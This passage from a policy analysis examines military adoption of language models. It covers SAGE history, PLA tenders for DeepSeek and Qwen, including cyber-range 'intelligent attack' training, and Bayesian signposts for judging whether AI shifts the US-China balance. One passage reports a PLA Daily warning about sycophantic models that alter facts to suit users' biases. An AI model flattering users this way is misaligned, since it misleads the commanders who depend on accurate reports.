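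The combat project, SAGE, began after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. A committee led by the MIT physicist George Valley worked out that Soviet bombers could fly in under American radar. Closing the gaps would take many more radars and a computer to combine their signals as they arrived. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, in September 1950 a radar tracked a passing aircraft and sent the data by telephone line to MIT's Whirlwind computer, which displayed the result. This was the year before the 18-hour deployment calculation, so work on combat uses began before computers had succeeded at planning.

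SAGE's first centre went into operation in 1958. By the time the Air Force completed the system in 1963, it had hundreds of radars and 24 direction centres and had cost more than the Manhattan Project, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* notes that the main threat had by then shifted from bombers to missiles. No bombers attacked, so nobody knows how well SAGE would have stopped them. Still, most of the nearly two dozen Air Force command systems begun in the late 1950s descended from SAGE, according to Volmar (2019) in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*.

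Many analysts declared that warfare had changed for good after the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces used precision weapons and satellites. By then, 44 years had passed since SCOOP began. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* cautions that the United States also had strong supply chains, overwhelming control of the air and an inept opponent. Precision weapons also needed lasers and microchips, so slow adoption of computers explains only part of the delay.

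Some plans failed altogether. The Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s, meant to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically, remained a research programme, as Lindsay notes. Software that did reach the forces could also do harm. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) partly attributes accidents, such as the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, to design decisions that developers made years earlier with too little advice from the systems' users.

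### Could AI take less than forty years?

Ding and Dafoe date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s, so a delay like electricity's would put the main military effects in the 2050s. Hegseth's strategy promises them within a decade, by about 2036. To meet that date, armed forces would have to adopt AI in roughly 60 percent of the time electricity took.

Language models can be distributed faster than early computers. The Air Force had to install its UNIVAC in a basement and build special centres for SAGE, whereas GenAI.mil spread within weeks because its users already had computers and a network. But as with electricity, access shouldn't be counted as adoption, because a new website doesn't change who may approve a strike or share a stock record.

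Agents may shorten the delay more, because they can do whole tasks. An electric motor was of limited use until someone redesigned the factory around it, but an agent can sometimes read the old forms, use the existing software and return the finished report, so the office has less to rebuild. Language models can also help write the software to connect systems, which earlier technologies had to wait for. Transportation Command's wartime apps are an example of how quickly a small team can now build software. The ability to connect systems quickly is the best reason to expect a shorter delay, since missing connections cause much of it. It helps less where a unit refuses to share its data, or where a commander has to trust a new procedure with people's lives.

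AI also helps to produce better AI. Models now write code and run experiments for the companies that train their successors, which dynamos and early computers could not do. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether this might make AI a special case. If it does, the history of electricity could be a poor guide to how capable models will be in ten years.

Ding and Dafoe say forecasters often mistake rapid progress in a technology for rapid military use of it. The US Navy, for example, argued over radio for 15 years when the equipment already worked, and better radios would not have removed the admirals' main objection.

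Office work could therefore change within a few years, while training, command and weapons production would take much longer to change. Rivals would also face a shorter delay, so if China can adopt the same kinds of tools just as quickly, the United States might benefit sooner but keep its lead for less time.

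## How is China's military using language models?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants language models for much the same work as the Pentagon does, from medical records to command systems. Public records show far more about what the PLA has asked for than about what it uses, and nobody has publicly identified an operation in which it used a language model. The lack of evidence about use matters because American adoption shifts the military balance only if China gains less from its own.

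### Papers, tenders, purchases and use

A research paper or patent shows that someone had an idea and perhaps tested it. A tender shows that a unit wanted to buy something, and an award notice shows that it chose a supplier. Only a report from inside a unit shows that the software arrived and that people use it.

| | Papers and patents | Tenders | Purchases | Use in a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
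| Administrative | Little reported | Office network, medical records | None clearly identified | Menus and flight debriefs, perhaps without a language model |
| Operational support | News summaries, satellite images | Translation, drafting, web monitoring | Disease warnings (likely), intelligence software (the supplier's claim) | None confirmed |
| Combat | Target recognition, drones | Command systems, groups of drones, cyber attack training | None clearly identified | A demonstration with simulated targets, perhaps without a language model |

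Most of the tenders name DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models caught up with those of many American competitors in early 2025. Counts of these tenders vary widely. Taiwan News (2025) cites a Reuters count of about a dozen that year. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, found dozens in six months. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, counted more than 150 references by late May, some of them to the same document.

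These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement site posts every day. But they may understate adoption. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the values a model learns in training, so a unit with suitable computers can download a model without issuing a tender.

### Offices, kitchens and hospitals

The closest known Chinese counterpart to GenAI.mil is a system requested in an October 2024 tender, which called for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes this tender among several notices that two committees of the US House of Representatives collected. Another tender, from July 2026, asked for DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. Neither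 tender shows that office staff or doctors have used the software.

Chinese military newspapers describe software in use but seldom say what kind it is. In PLA Daily's *数智做“加法” 负担做“减法”* (2026), an air force supply clerk plans a week of meals in minutes with a purchasing system his unit built, though an ordinary database could do that. In PLA Daily's *飞行复盘有了“数智搭档”* (2026), pilots elsewhere review their mock fights with a "digital partner" that displays the engagement and brings up comments on its key moments. Either a language model or an instructor might write those comments.

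Some paperwork still isn't digital. One brigade's secrecy office delivers documents to its battalions in the field by car, and PLA Daily's *“文件专车”开进驻训地* (2026) presents this as an improvement. Secrecy may justify keeping these documents off a network, but a language model can't summarise them if they exist only on paper.

### Intelligence and planning

The evidence is strongest for intelligence work that uses public sources, such as news sites and social media. Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or trying to buy it for intelligence work. Another fifteen were plausible but too vague to confirm, partly because Chinese documents often refer only to a "large model", which may or may not generate text.

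One of the three was a system to spot early signs of infectious disease online. A tender appeared in November 2024 and a company called Zhongke Wenge came first in the bidding the next month, so the system was probably bought. The software company TRS also says the PLA's National Defence University is a customer for its intelligence model, which is built on DeepSeek. Haver warns that suppliers have reason to exaggerate how well their products work, but a supplier's claim to have a customer is easier to believe than its claims about performance.

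In August 2025, a PLA unit issued a tender for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They work at CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*. An American intelligence office would want help with much the same support work.

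PLA researchers have also used American models to train their own. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Many of them describe distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's output. Researchers in Unit 96941, which does military intelligence and cyber work, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Their research paper doesn't establish that the unit uses the finished model in its daily work.

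In logistics, the PLA seems mostly to be encouraging experiments. Xie and Li (2026) report in *首届“智管杯”部队装备精细化管理算法应用大赛举办* that the PLA held the final of its first contest for equipment-management algorithms on 4 December 2026. As in the United States, many such algorithms probably aren't language models.

### Command systems, drones and cyber attack

In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with both Qwen and DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Either system would count as combat use if it worked as described, but command systems also carry routine reports. The requests also don't show how well the suppliers did.

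Several of the combat examples probably involve AI other than language models. The Reuters review includes a paper on shrinking an image-processing model so that drones can navigate and find targets after losing contact with their operators. Another paper describes a target-recognition model running on field hardware in simulated operations at sea. Both seem to be vision models. PLA Daily's *“专属数据池”涵蓄智胜动能* (2026) describes a demonstration in which software matched combat units to simulated targets according to their positions and weapons, and compares the process to food delivery. A scheduling algorithm could do this without a language model.

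Weapons makers' announcements are even weaker evidence. In February 2025 the state-owned company Norinco unveiled a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that could carry out support missions on its own at 50 km/h, according to TechCentral's *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). "Powered by" could mean that DeepSeek steers the vehicle or only that it interprets typed orders. The PLA also issued a tender for packs of AI-powered robot dogs in November 2024, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the PLA received them, Taipei Times (2025) reports.

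The notices are most explicit about cyber attack. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network on which staff practise, and required "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a notice that a unit in Anhui province published in March 2025. The two notices may cover stages of one project, so counting both could overstate the PLA's interest. The House committees also reported with "moderate confidence" that a PLA cyber intelligence unit had a channel to Zhipu, because people associated with the unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters. The committees couldn't say what the visitors discussed.

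Cheung and Lau cite papers by Chinese military researchers that consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and its V3 model prone to risky output, such as assigning targets too aggressively. The contrast is odd because DeepSeek released both models with 671 billion parameters, though the researchers may have tested smaller versions. Cheung and Lau called adoption "nascent" in October 2025, and the tenders since then don't show how far it has progressed.

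### What the PLA makes of Maven

Chinese officers follow the American example closely. In October 2026, China Military Online's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* described Maven as a standing part of American joint command. The article says Maven screened more than 1,000 important targets in Iran and cut the time from finding a target to striking it to minutes, and that it distinguished military from civilian targets well during the raid on Venezuela. The article attributes its account of these operations to foreign media, so it isn't independent evidence that Maven worked.

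The article also lists weaknesses. Jamming, city terrain and camouflage make Maven less accurate, storing secret data in one place makes it vulnerable, and the volume of output can overwhelm a commander. An officer planning to fight the United States could use this list to decide what to attack. The article doesn't mention the school in Minab, although it would have been the obvious example of a misjudged target.

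Other Chinese commentary shares the American sceptics' doubts. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("military rules before algorithms", 2026) argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command, and that a technical lead doesn't turn into fighting ability by itself. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026) reports that in June the newspaper warned of models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. Newspaper articles are a poor guide to what units do, but these make it hard to argue that the PLA has overlooked the American experience or its problems.

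### What would turn adoption into an advantage

| Factor | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The most capable models, under contract | Strong models that anyone can download, some months behind |
| Computing | Better chips, but too few on secret networks | Export controls, so a mix of Chinese chips and attempts to get American ones |
| Data | Plentiful from operations, but scattered among units | Little from combat, and hard to use for training when secret |
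| Junior staff | Orders to use AI every day | Encouragement to experiment, with strong warnings about leaks |
| Recent combat | The war with Iran | No major war since 1979 |

American models are ahead of Chinese ones, but not by much. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Its example is a Zhipu model that matched the hacking ability of an American model from five months earlier. Five months isn't much less than six, so the larger change is in what a model five months behind can now do. CNAS (2026) similarly recommends judging Chinese models by their abilities rather than by their distance from the best American ones. One advantage for China is that no company can take back a model the PLA has already downloaded, whereas the Pentagon lost access to Claude in a contract dispute.

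Computing power is a more lasting constraint, though it limits training more than use. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with two models, although American law bars the chips from export to China. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and just fit on two of the chips. Sixteen chips could serve one laboratory well, but serving a whole army would take thousands. Cheung and Lau report that the PLA is also buying hardware based on Huawei's chips.

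The American and Chinese militaries both have problems with their data. American units keep theirs in private spreadsheets, and Chinese researchers cited by Haver complain that they have too little training material and that state secrets are difficult to use for training. Haver adds that a model trained on analysis written to fit Communist Party ideology may repeat that bias to commanders, a problem more specific to China.

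Junior staff probably have more freedom to use AI in the United States than in China. Marines at any level of command can get Maven accounts. One unit of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same high command as the PLA, gives its members a card on safe AI use. Beijing Daily's *部队官兵应该如何使用AI？* (2026) describes a soldier consulting the card before asking a chatbot how to run better with a heavy load. This example involves only one unit and a public chatbot, so it is weak evidence of what analysts may do on closed networks. The May 2026 request for DeepSeek, Qwen and two other model families to build agents on an isolated network suggests that some staff will have much more freedom to experiment.

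The PLA may also have more to gain from each user. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related tenders from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that the PLA sees decision support systems partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Such software could help inexperienced officers most, but they are also the least likely to notice its mistakes. Most of the tenders had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suits quick experiments better than equipping a whole force.

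Combat experience is the clearest American advantage, because staff learned in Iran which tools they used under pressure and which errors went undetected. Those lessons may apply poorly to a war with China.

### Why equal gains cancel out

Suppose two rival headquarters each have 600 staff planning operations and 400 doing paperwork. A language model cuts paperwork by a quarter for everyone who uses it, and commanders move the freed staff into planning.

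| Adoption by side A | Adoption by side B | Planners in A | Planners in B | A's planners relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 600 | 600 | 1.00 |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 700 | 700 | 1.00 |
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 680 | 620 | 1.10 |
| 80 percent | 80 percent | 680 | 680 | 1.00 |
| 20 percent | 80 percent | 620 | 680 | 0.91 |

If both sides fully adopt language models, each has a sixth more planners, so neither gains an advantage. If A adopts them faster, it has about 10 percent more planners than B until B catches up. That lead matters most if a war happens before then. Even so, aircraft and missiles may limit combat power more than planning does.

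Language models can shift the military balance even when both sides adopt them equally, if one side needs the help more. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have to move supplies across the Pacific while Chinese forces fought close to home, so better supply planning might help the Americans more. Faster targeting might help whichever side had more missiles left.

Applying the example to real forces requires an adoption rate for each side. The Pentagon's user counts give a rough rate for American office work. There is no comparable figure for the PLA, and its tenders would look much the same whether 5 percent or 50 percent of its staff used a language model every day. Award notices are better evidence than tenders, and CSET has collected 2,857 of them, but they cover AI of every kind and don't show whether staff use it.

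The public record may also be shrinking. The tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online, so a future fall in the number of visible tenders could reflect more secrecy rather than less buying. The available evidence shows that China isn't ignoring language models, but not which army is adopting them faster or whether either has gained on the other.

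## What do ties between AI companies and armed forces reveal?

Ties between AI companies and armed forces show which models a force can use and how much it depends on the companies that make them. They reveal very little about the military balance, because armed forces would sign most of the same contracts whether or not language models were about to change who wins wars. To learn about the balance, an outsider needs evidence that would differ between those two cases.

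### Choosing what to watch

Around 1990, RAND, a research organisation that works for the US armed forces, developed a method to help the Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by Dewar, Builder and colleagues, explains that planners list the assumptions behind a plan, identify those that could fail, and choose signposts to warn them. It defines a signpost as "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption". To count as clear, a signpost must be unambiguous and not staged to mislead. RAND's later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

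One example comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. The platform made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to leave no more than 35 percent of their oil and gas markets to the Soviet Union, and prices could collapse if they dropped that limit. Shell's planners reasoned that dropping the limit would take a political thaw, and they listed people who might lead one, including Mikhail Gorbachev and a reforming economist. In 1985 Gorbachev brought the economist to Moscow as his chief adviser.

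That appointment was a good signpost because it would have been unlikely without reform. The story is weaker evidence for the method, since people tend to retell the forecasts that worked. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that a planning method works.

They also describe an ambiguous signpost. Suppose the Army assumes that the United States will remain the world's policeman, and the United Nations then steps in to settle a conflict. One intervention doesn't show that the UN has taken over the role, and even seven in a row might not. Each is only a "corroborating instance", which planners have to weigh against contrary instances. A Pentagon contract with an AI company is similarly ambiguous evidence.

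Dewar and colleagues found signposts clearer for technology than for politics, because a new weapon goes through visible demonstrations, such as missile test flights, before it reaches the troops. A language model can be deployed on a secret network without any activity that satellites could photograph.

Here we test the assumption that language models won't clearly change the military balance between the United States and China within the next five years.

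### Evidence that fits every answer

Richards Heuer wrote articles about the same problem for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, and later collected them in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* explains diagnosticity with a medical example. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps a doctor identify the illness, because many illnesses cause a fever.

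Heuer recommends a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how likely it would be if each hypothesis were true. If it is about equally likely under every hypothesis, it has no diagnostic value and the analyst can remove it.

In Heuer's example, an analyst has to judge whether Iraq will retaliate for the 1993 US bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement is useless as evidence because he might promise restraint or threaten an attack regardless of what he plans to do. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be useful evidence because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something. Heuer invented the evidence to illustrate the method.

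He warns that anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits a favourite theory, because most of it will also fit rival theories. Contracts, user totals, posters and press releases are equally consistent with the view that AI is transforming war and the view that the Pentagon is buying office software.

The National Academies call this perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence analysis, and American agencies have taught it in introductory classes. Its popularity doesn't show that it makes analysts right more often. But the question Heuer asks about each piece of evidence is sound and can be expressed in numbers.

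### A worked example

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a near-term shift in the balance is under way. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that fit what the observer knows, a shift is under way in 100.

If an armed force is 95 percent likely to sign an office contract with an AI company when a shift is under way, and 90 percent likely to sign one when it is not, the contract is only weak evidence of a shift. An observation that is 60 percent likely if a shift is under way and 10 percent likely if not would be stronger evidence.

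| | Office contract | Stronger observation |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a shift in which it happens | 95 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Worlds without a shift in which it happens | 810 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Chance of a shift after seeing it | 95 / 905, or about 10.5 percent | 60 / 150, or 40 percent |

The contract barely changes the estimate because it was almost as likely to appear without a shift as with one. It was almost certain to appear if a shift was under way, but that is only about 1.06 times its likelihood otherwise. The stronger observation is about 6 times as likely with a shift as without one, but it still leaves the shift less likely than not because the observer started out doubtful.

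Someone who began at 50 percent would move to about 51 percent after the contract and 86 percent after the stronger observation. So people with different views on AI and war can agree that the contract is poor evidence.

Counting four contracts, one for each company the Pentagon hired in 2025, would raise the 10 percent only to about 12 percent, even if each were independent evidence, which they weren't.

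### Seven observations, from weakest to strongest

The same calculation gives a rough ranking of the evidence people usually cite. The likelihoods are guesses that someone with better information could replace.

| Observation | Likelihood if a shift is under way | Likelihood if not | A 10 percent chance becomes | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office contract | 95% | 90% | 10.5% | Yes |
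| High user count | 95% | 85% | 11% | Yes, but not what it counts |
| Access to classified networks | 90% | 75% | 12% | The agreement, but seldom the use |
| Permanent budget line | 85% | 60% | 14% | Mostly |
| Fast pace of strikes in a war | 70% | 40% | 16% | Yes, but not the cause |
| Changed doctrine or staffing | 60% | 20% | 25% | Partly |
| Clear gain in a fair exercise | 60% | 10% | 40% | Rarely |

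Armed forces advertise their contracts with AI companies and their user totals, but these are mostly the least informative evidence. They keep much of the better evidence secret.

A contract shows that staff are allowed to use a model, and sometimes on what terms. It can mislead about timing, because signing is now the quick part of the process. Croxton reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that choosing a supplier can take less than ten days, but that the whole process, from the first announcement to permission to run on the Pentagon's networks, could take 18 months. Stanley also said that "AI in everything" would happen whatever the Pentagon did. If he is right, there will be AI contracts almost whatever else happens.

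User counts show how widely a tool has spread, but a commander can raise them by ordering troops to use it. According to DefenseScoop, for example, the Marine Corps has made ODIN, its reporting tool on Maven, compulsory for situation reports.

Officials' accounts of Maven's growth also differ. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), given to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley reported a four-fold increase in users during the Iran war and a total of over 50,000. Another official later said that Maven already had about 50,000 in January. Stanley may have been describing growth in one region, or using an old total.

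**Classified access** is slightly better evidence of combat use, because the supplier has to meet stricter security requirements and the model can reach secret data. But staff also write memos and search documents on secret networks. Lack of access would be more informative, since a model that can't open secret files can hardly help rank secret targets.

The memo that made Maven a programme of record, with a permanent budget line, promised it "stable funding and resourcing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Permanent funding doesn't prove a programme's value. Stanley told the subcommittee that the Pentagon's older programmes of record too often produced tools that were obsolete when they arrived. The money also covers more than language models, since CSIS lists generative AI as only one of Maven's components.

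A fast campaign shows that the whole force works, but not which part was responsible for the speed or whether the force could do the same against a stronger enemy. The official figures are also imprecise. Stanley said in one part of a statement that Maven and a related data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell "from weeks to hours".

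Going from one day to one second is 86,400 times faster, while going from one week to one hour is 168 times faster. He may have meant two different tasks, such as checking one target and coordinating a whole list. No one can test either figure without a definition of the task and a starting point, and neither figure isolates the language model's effect.

Evidence from war can also come too late to be useful. Dewar and colleagues mention the anti-tank weapons that surprised observers in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. They recommend taking precautions in advance when the first clear sign may be a battle.

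**Doctrine and staffing.** Stanley said the organisations that have done best with AI changed how they operate instead of simply automating what they already did. Such changes are good evidence because they are risky. A general who gives up half of a planning staff will be in trouble if the software fails, so few would do it for show. But a service may cut posts to save money and mention AI afterwards, and a new manual may describe what the service hopes units will do more than what they actually do. Outsiders can read many of the manuals but seldom see wartime staffing plans.

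A fair exercise comes closest to isolating a tool's effect, because it compares equally trained teams that differ only in whether they have the tool. The Air Force's DASH experiments did not meet this standard. Breaking Defense reports that in the third round, organisers used unclassified approximations of real performance data because getting new software approved for the secret data might have taken months. The officers and airmen were used to the real data, and one of them had only two years' training. An exercise with experienced staff and familiar data might have produced a much smaller gap between teams with and without the tool.

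The Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises with Maven had a numerical goal, a feature worth copying. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the series, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if 20 people shared the work equally. A numerical goal makes it harder to declare an exercise a success if it fell short, but this one doesn't measure how many decisions were right.

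Selective publication could make even a fair exercise weak evidence. Suppose an armed force runs ten exercises and publishes only the best result. If each has a 10 percent chance of showing a large gain when no shift is under way, at least one will show such a gain about 65 percent of the time. The published success would then raise a 10 percent estimate that a shift is under way to only about 15 percent, rather than 40.

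### Office use doesn't rule out combat use

Heavy office use of language models is weak evidence for or against their use in combat. A million people drafting memos with them would be evidence against combat use only if heavy office use were more common when combat use is absent than when it is present.

Office use could crowd out combat use if the two competed for something scarce, such as computing power. But secret work needs separate clouds, so writing a memo on GenAI.mil takes little capacity from it. In March 2026 the Pentagon had more than a million office users and a language model in its main targeting platform, so office use evidently hadn't crowded out combat use there.

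Silence is also easy to misread. Heuer advises analysts to note what is missing as well as what they see, but missing evidence is informative only if an observer would probably have noticed it had it existed. In the worked example, if outsiders would always hear about the stronger observation, hearing nothing would lower the estimate from 10 percent to about 5. If only one case in four became public, silence would lower it only to about 9.

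Heuer distinguishes unproven hypotheses from disproved ones and tells analysts to keep considering the unproven ones. For example, nobody has publicly identified an operation in which China's army used a language model. Chinese combat use is therefore unproven, but the lack of public evidence does little to disprove it, because the army would have every reason to hide such use.

Officials may also exaggerate what AI can do. Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence and who would have a motive. American officials have a motive because they want to deter China and persuade Congress to pay for AI. Their figures may still be true, but a claim about speed is much easier to fake than the reorganisation of a headquarters.

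### Why the ties are still worth watching

The best reason to watch ties between AI companies and armed forces is that they indicate what a force could do next. They are evidence of its access to AI, its dependence on the companies, and how quickly new uses could spread, but they reveal little about its present combat power.

An observer can learn more about access from a missing contract than from a signed one. In the worked example, the force fails to sign an office contract in 5 of the 100 worlds with a shift and 90 of the 900 without one. Seeing no contract would therefore lower the estimated probability of a shift from 10 percent to about 5, a much larger change than seeing a signed one would produce.

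This reasoning works much less well for China, whose army can download capable models without a contract. A difference between the number of American and Chinese contracts would mostly reflect how the two countries' armed forces obtain software.

An armed force's dependence on an AI company becomes clear when the relationship ends. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, which is fairly quick for a large bureaucracy but slow in a war. An observer who knows how many suppliers a force has and how long it takes to switch can estimate how badly a dispute or technical failure would hurt it.

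A force also depends on the buildings where its models run. Stanley testified that Iranian drones and missiles attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, though he didn't say whether the attacks interrupted any American military work. A contract that names a cloud provider may therefore also point to something an enemy could attack. The Pentagon is responding by building its own computing in three sizes, from national centres of more than 100 megawatts to portable units of up to one megawatt that can work without a connection.

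How quickly a model could spread to new uses depends largely on which data it can already read. Stanley testified that the Pentagon is splitting its main data system in two. The older part, Advana, will keep supporting finance and audit, while a new War Data Platform will serve fighting units and intelligence staff. A company whose model can read only Advana is much further from combat use than one whose model can read the War Data Platform, even if their contracts are worth the same. The division isn't strict, since the new platform also carries logistics and personnel data.

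These are good reasons for a rival's planners to track the ties, and for Congress to ask for details of the contracts, including which data each model can access.

### Better signposts

Dewar and colleagues recommend several signposts for each assumption, because it may fail in more than one way, and a plan for who will monitor them. A useful list for language models would also set its thresholds before the results arrive. Otherwise supporters could count any improvement as a revolution, and sceptics could raise the bar each time. The following thresholds could apply until the end of 2029:

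| Signpost | Threshold | What wouldn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Fair exercise | In two separate exercises, teams with a language model produce usable plans in half the time, with no more errors than equal teams whose software lacks the model | A win by the best of several tools, or a win over people with no software |
| Faster air planning | The Air Force cuts its 72-hour planning cycle to 48 hours or less in published doctrine, and a command keeps to it for 30 days | A demonstration of one step |
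| Smaller headquarters | A service cuts its main wartime planning staffs by a quarter, moves the posts to fighting units, and keeps the change for two years | Posts lost to budget cuts or resignations |
| Supply in a long fight | In a 90-day exercise with jammed communications, at least 90 percent of ammunition deliveries arrive on time, and equal teams without the model do clearly worse | The number of apps or users |
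| Chinese progress | Award notices and accounts from inside units show language models in planning work in at least three of the PLA's five theatre commands | Tenders, patents and company announcements |

The exact numbers are open to argument. Half the time is a demanding standard because the time staff spend checking the output could cancel out a smaller gain. The two-year rule for headquarters guards against counting a change that a new commander soon reverses. Dewar and colleagues cite a similar rule for book publishers, who might treat new bookshops as a sign of growing readership only if the shops survive for three years.

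The 90-day exercise would test the weakness that the Iran war exposed. Croxton reports that Stanley said the war had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The exercise would also be the most expensive item on the list. A simulation could replace part of it if the designers included late and false stock reports.

The Chinese signpost is necessary because the other four measure only American combat power. If the United States met three of them and China showed no comparable progress, the assumption of a stable balance would be in serious doubt. The Chinese threshold is easier to meet than the American ones because outsiders can see so little of the PLA. Meeting it would therefore show that China is using the models, but not how much it gains from them.

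Fair exercises that found little or no gain would be strong evidence against a near-term shift. If the Pentagon ran no such exercises or kept the results secret, the unmet signpost would not be evidence against a shift, so observers should record it as "unknown" rather than "no".

Most of the monitoring could start now. Anyone can check the Air Force's published doctrine, researchers already collect Chinese award notices, and Congress can ask about headquarters posts. The exercises are the hardest to observe, but Congress could require the Pentagon to register each exercise's design and threshold beforehand and then report every result, leaving out secret details. Registration would also prevent the Pentagon from publishing only the best of ten results.
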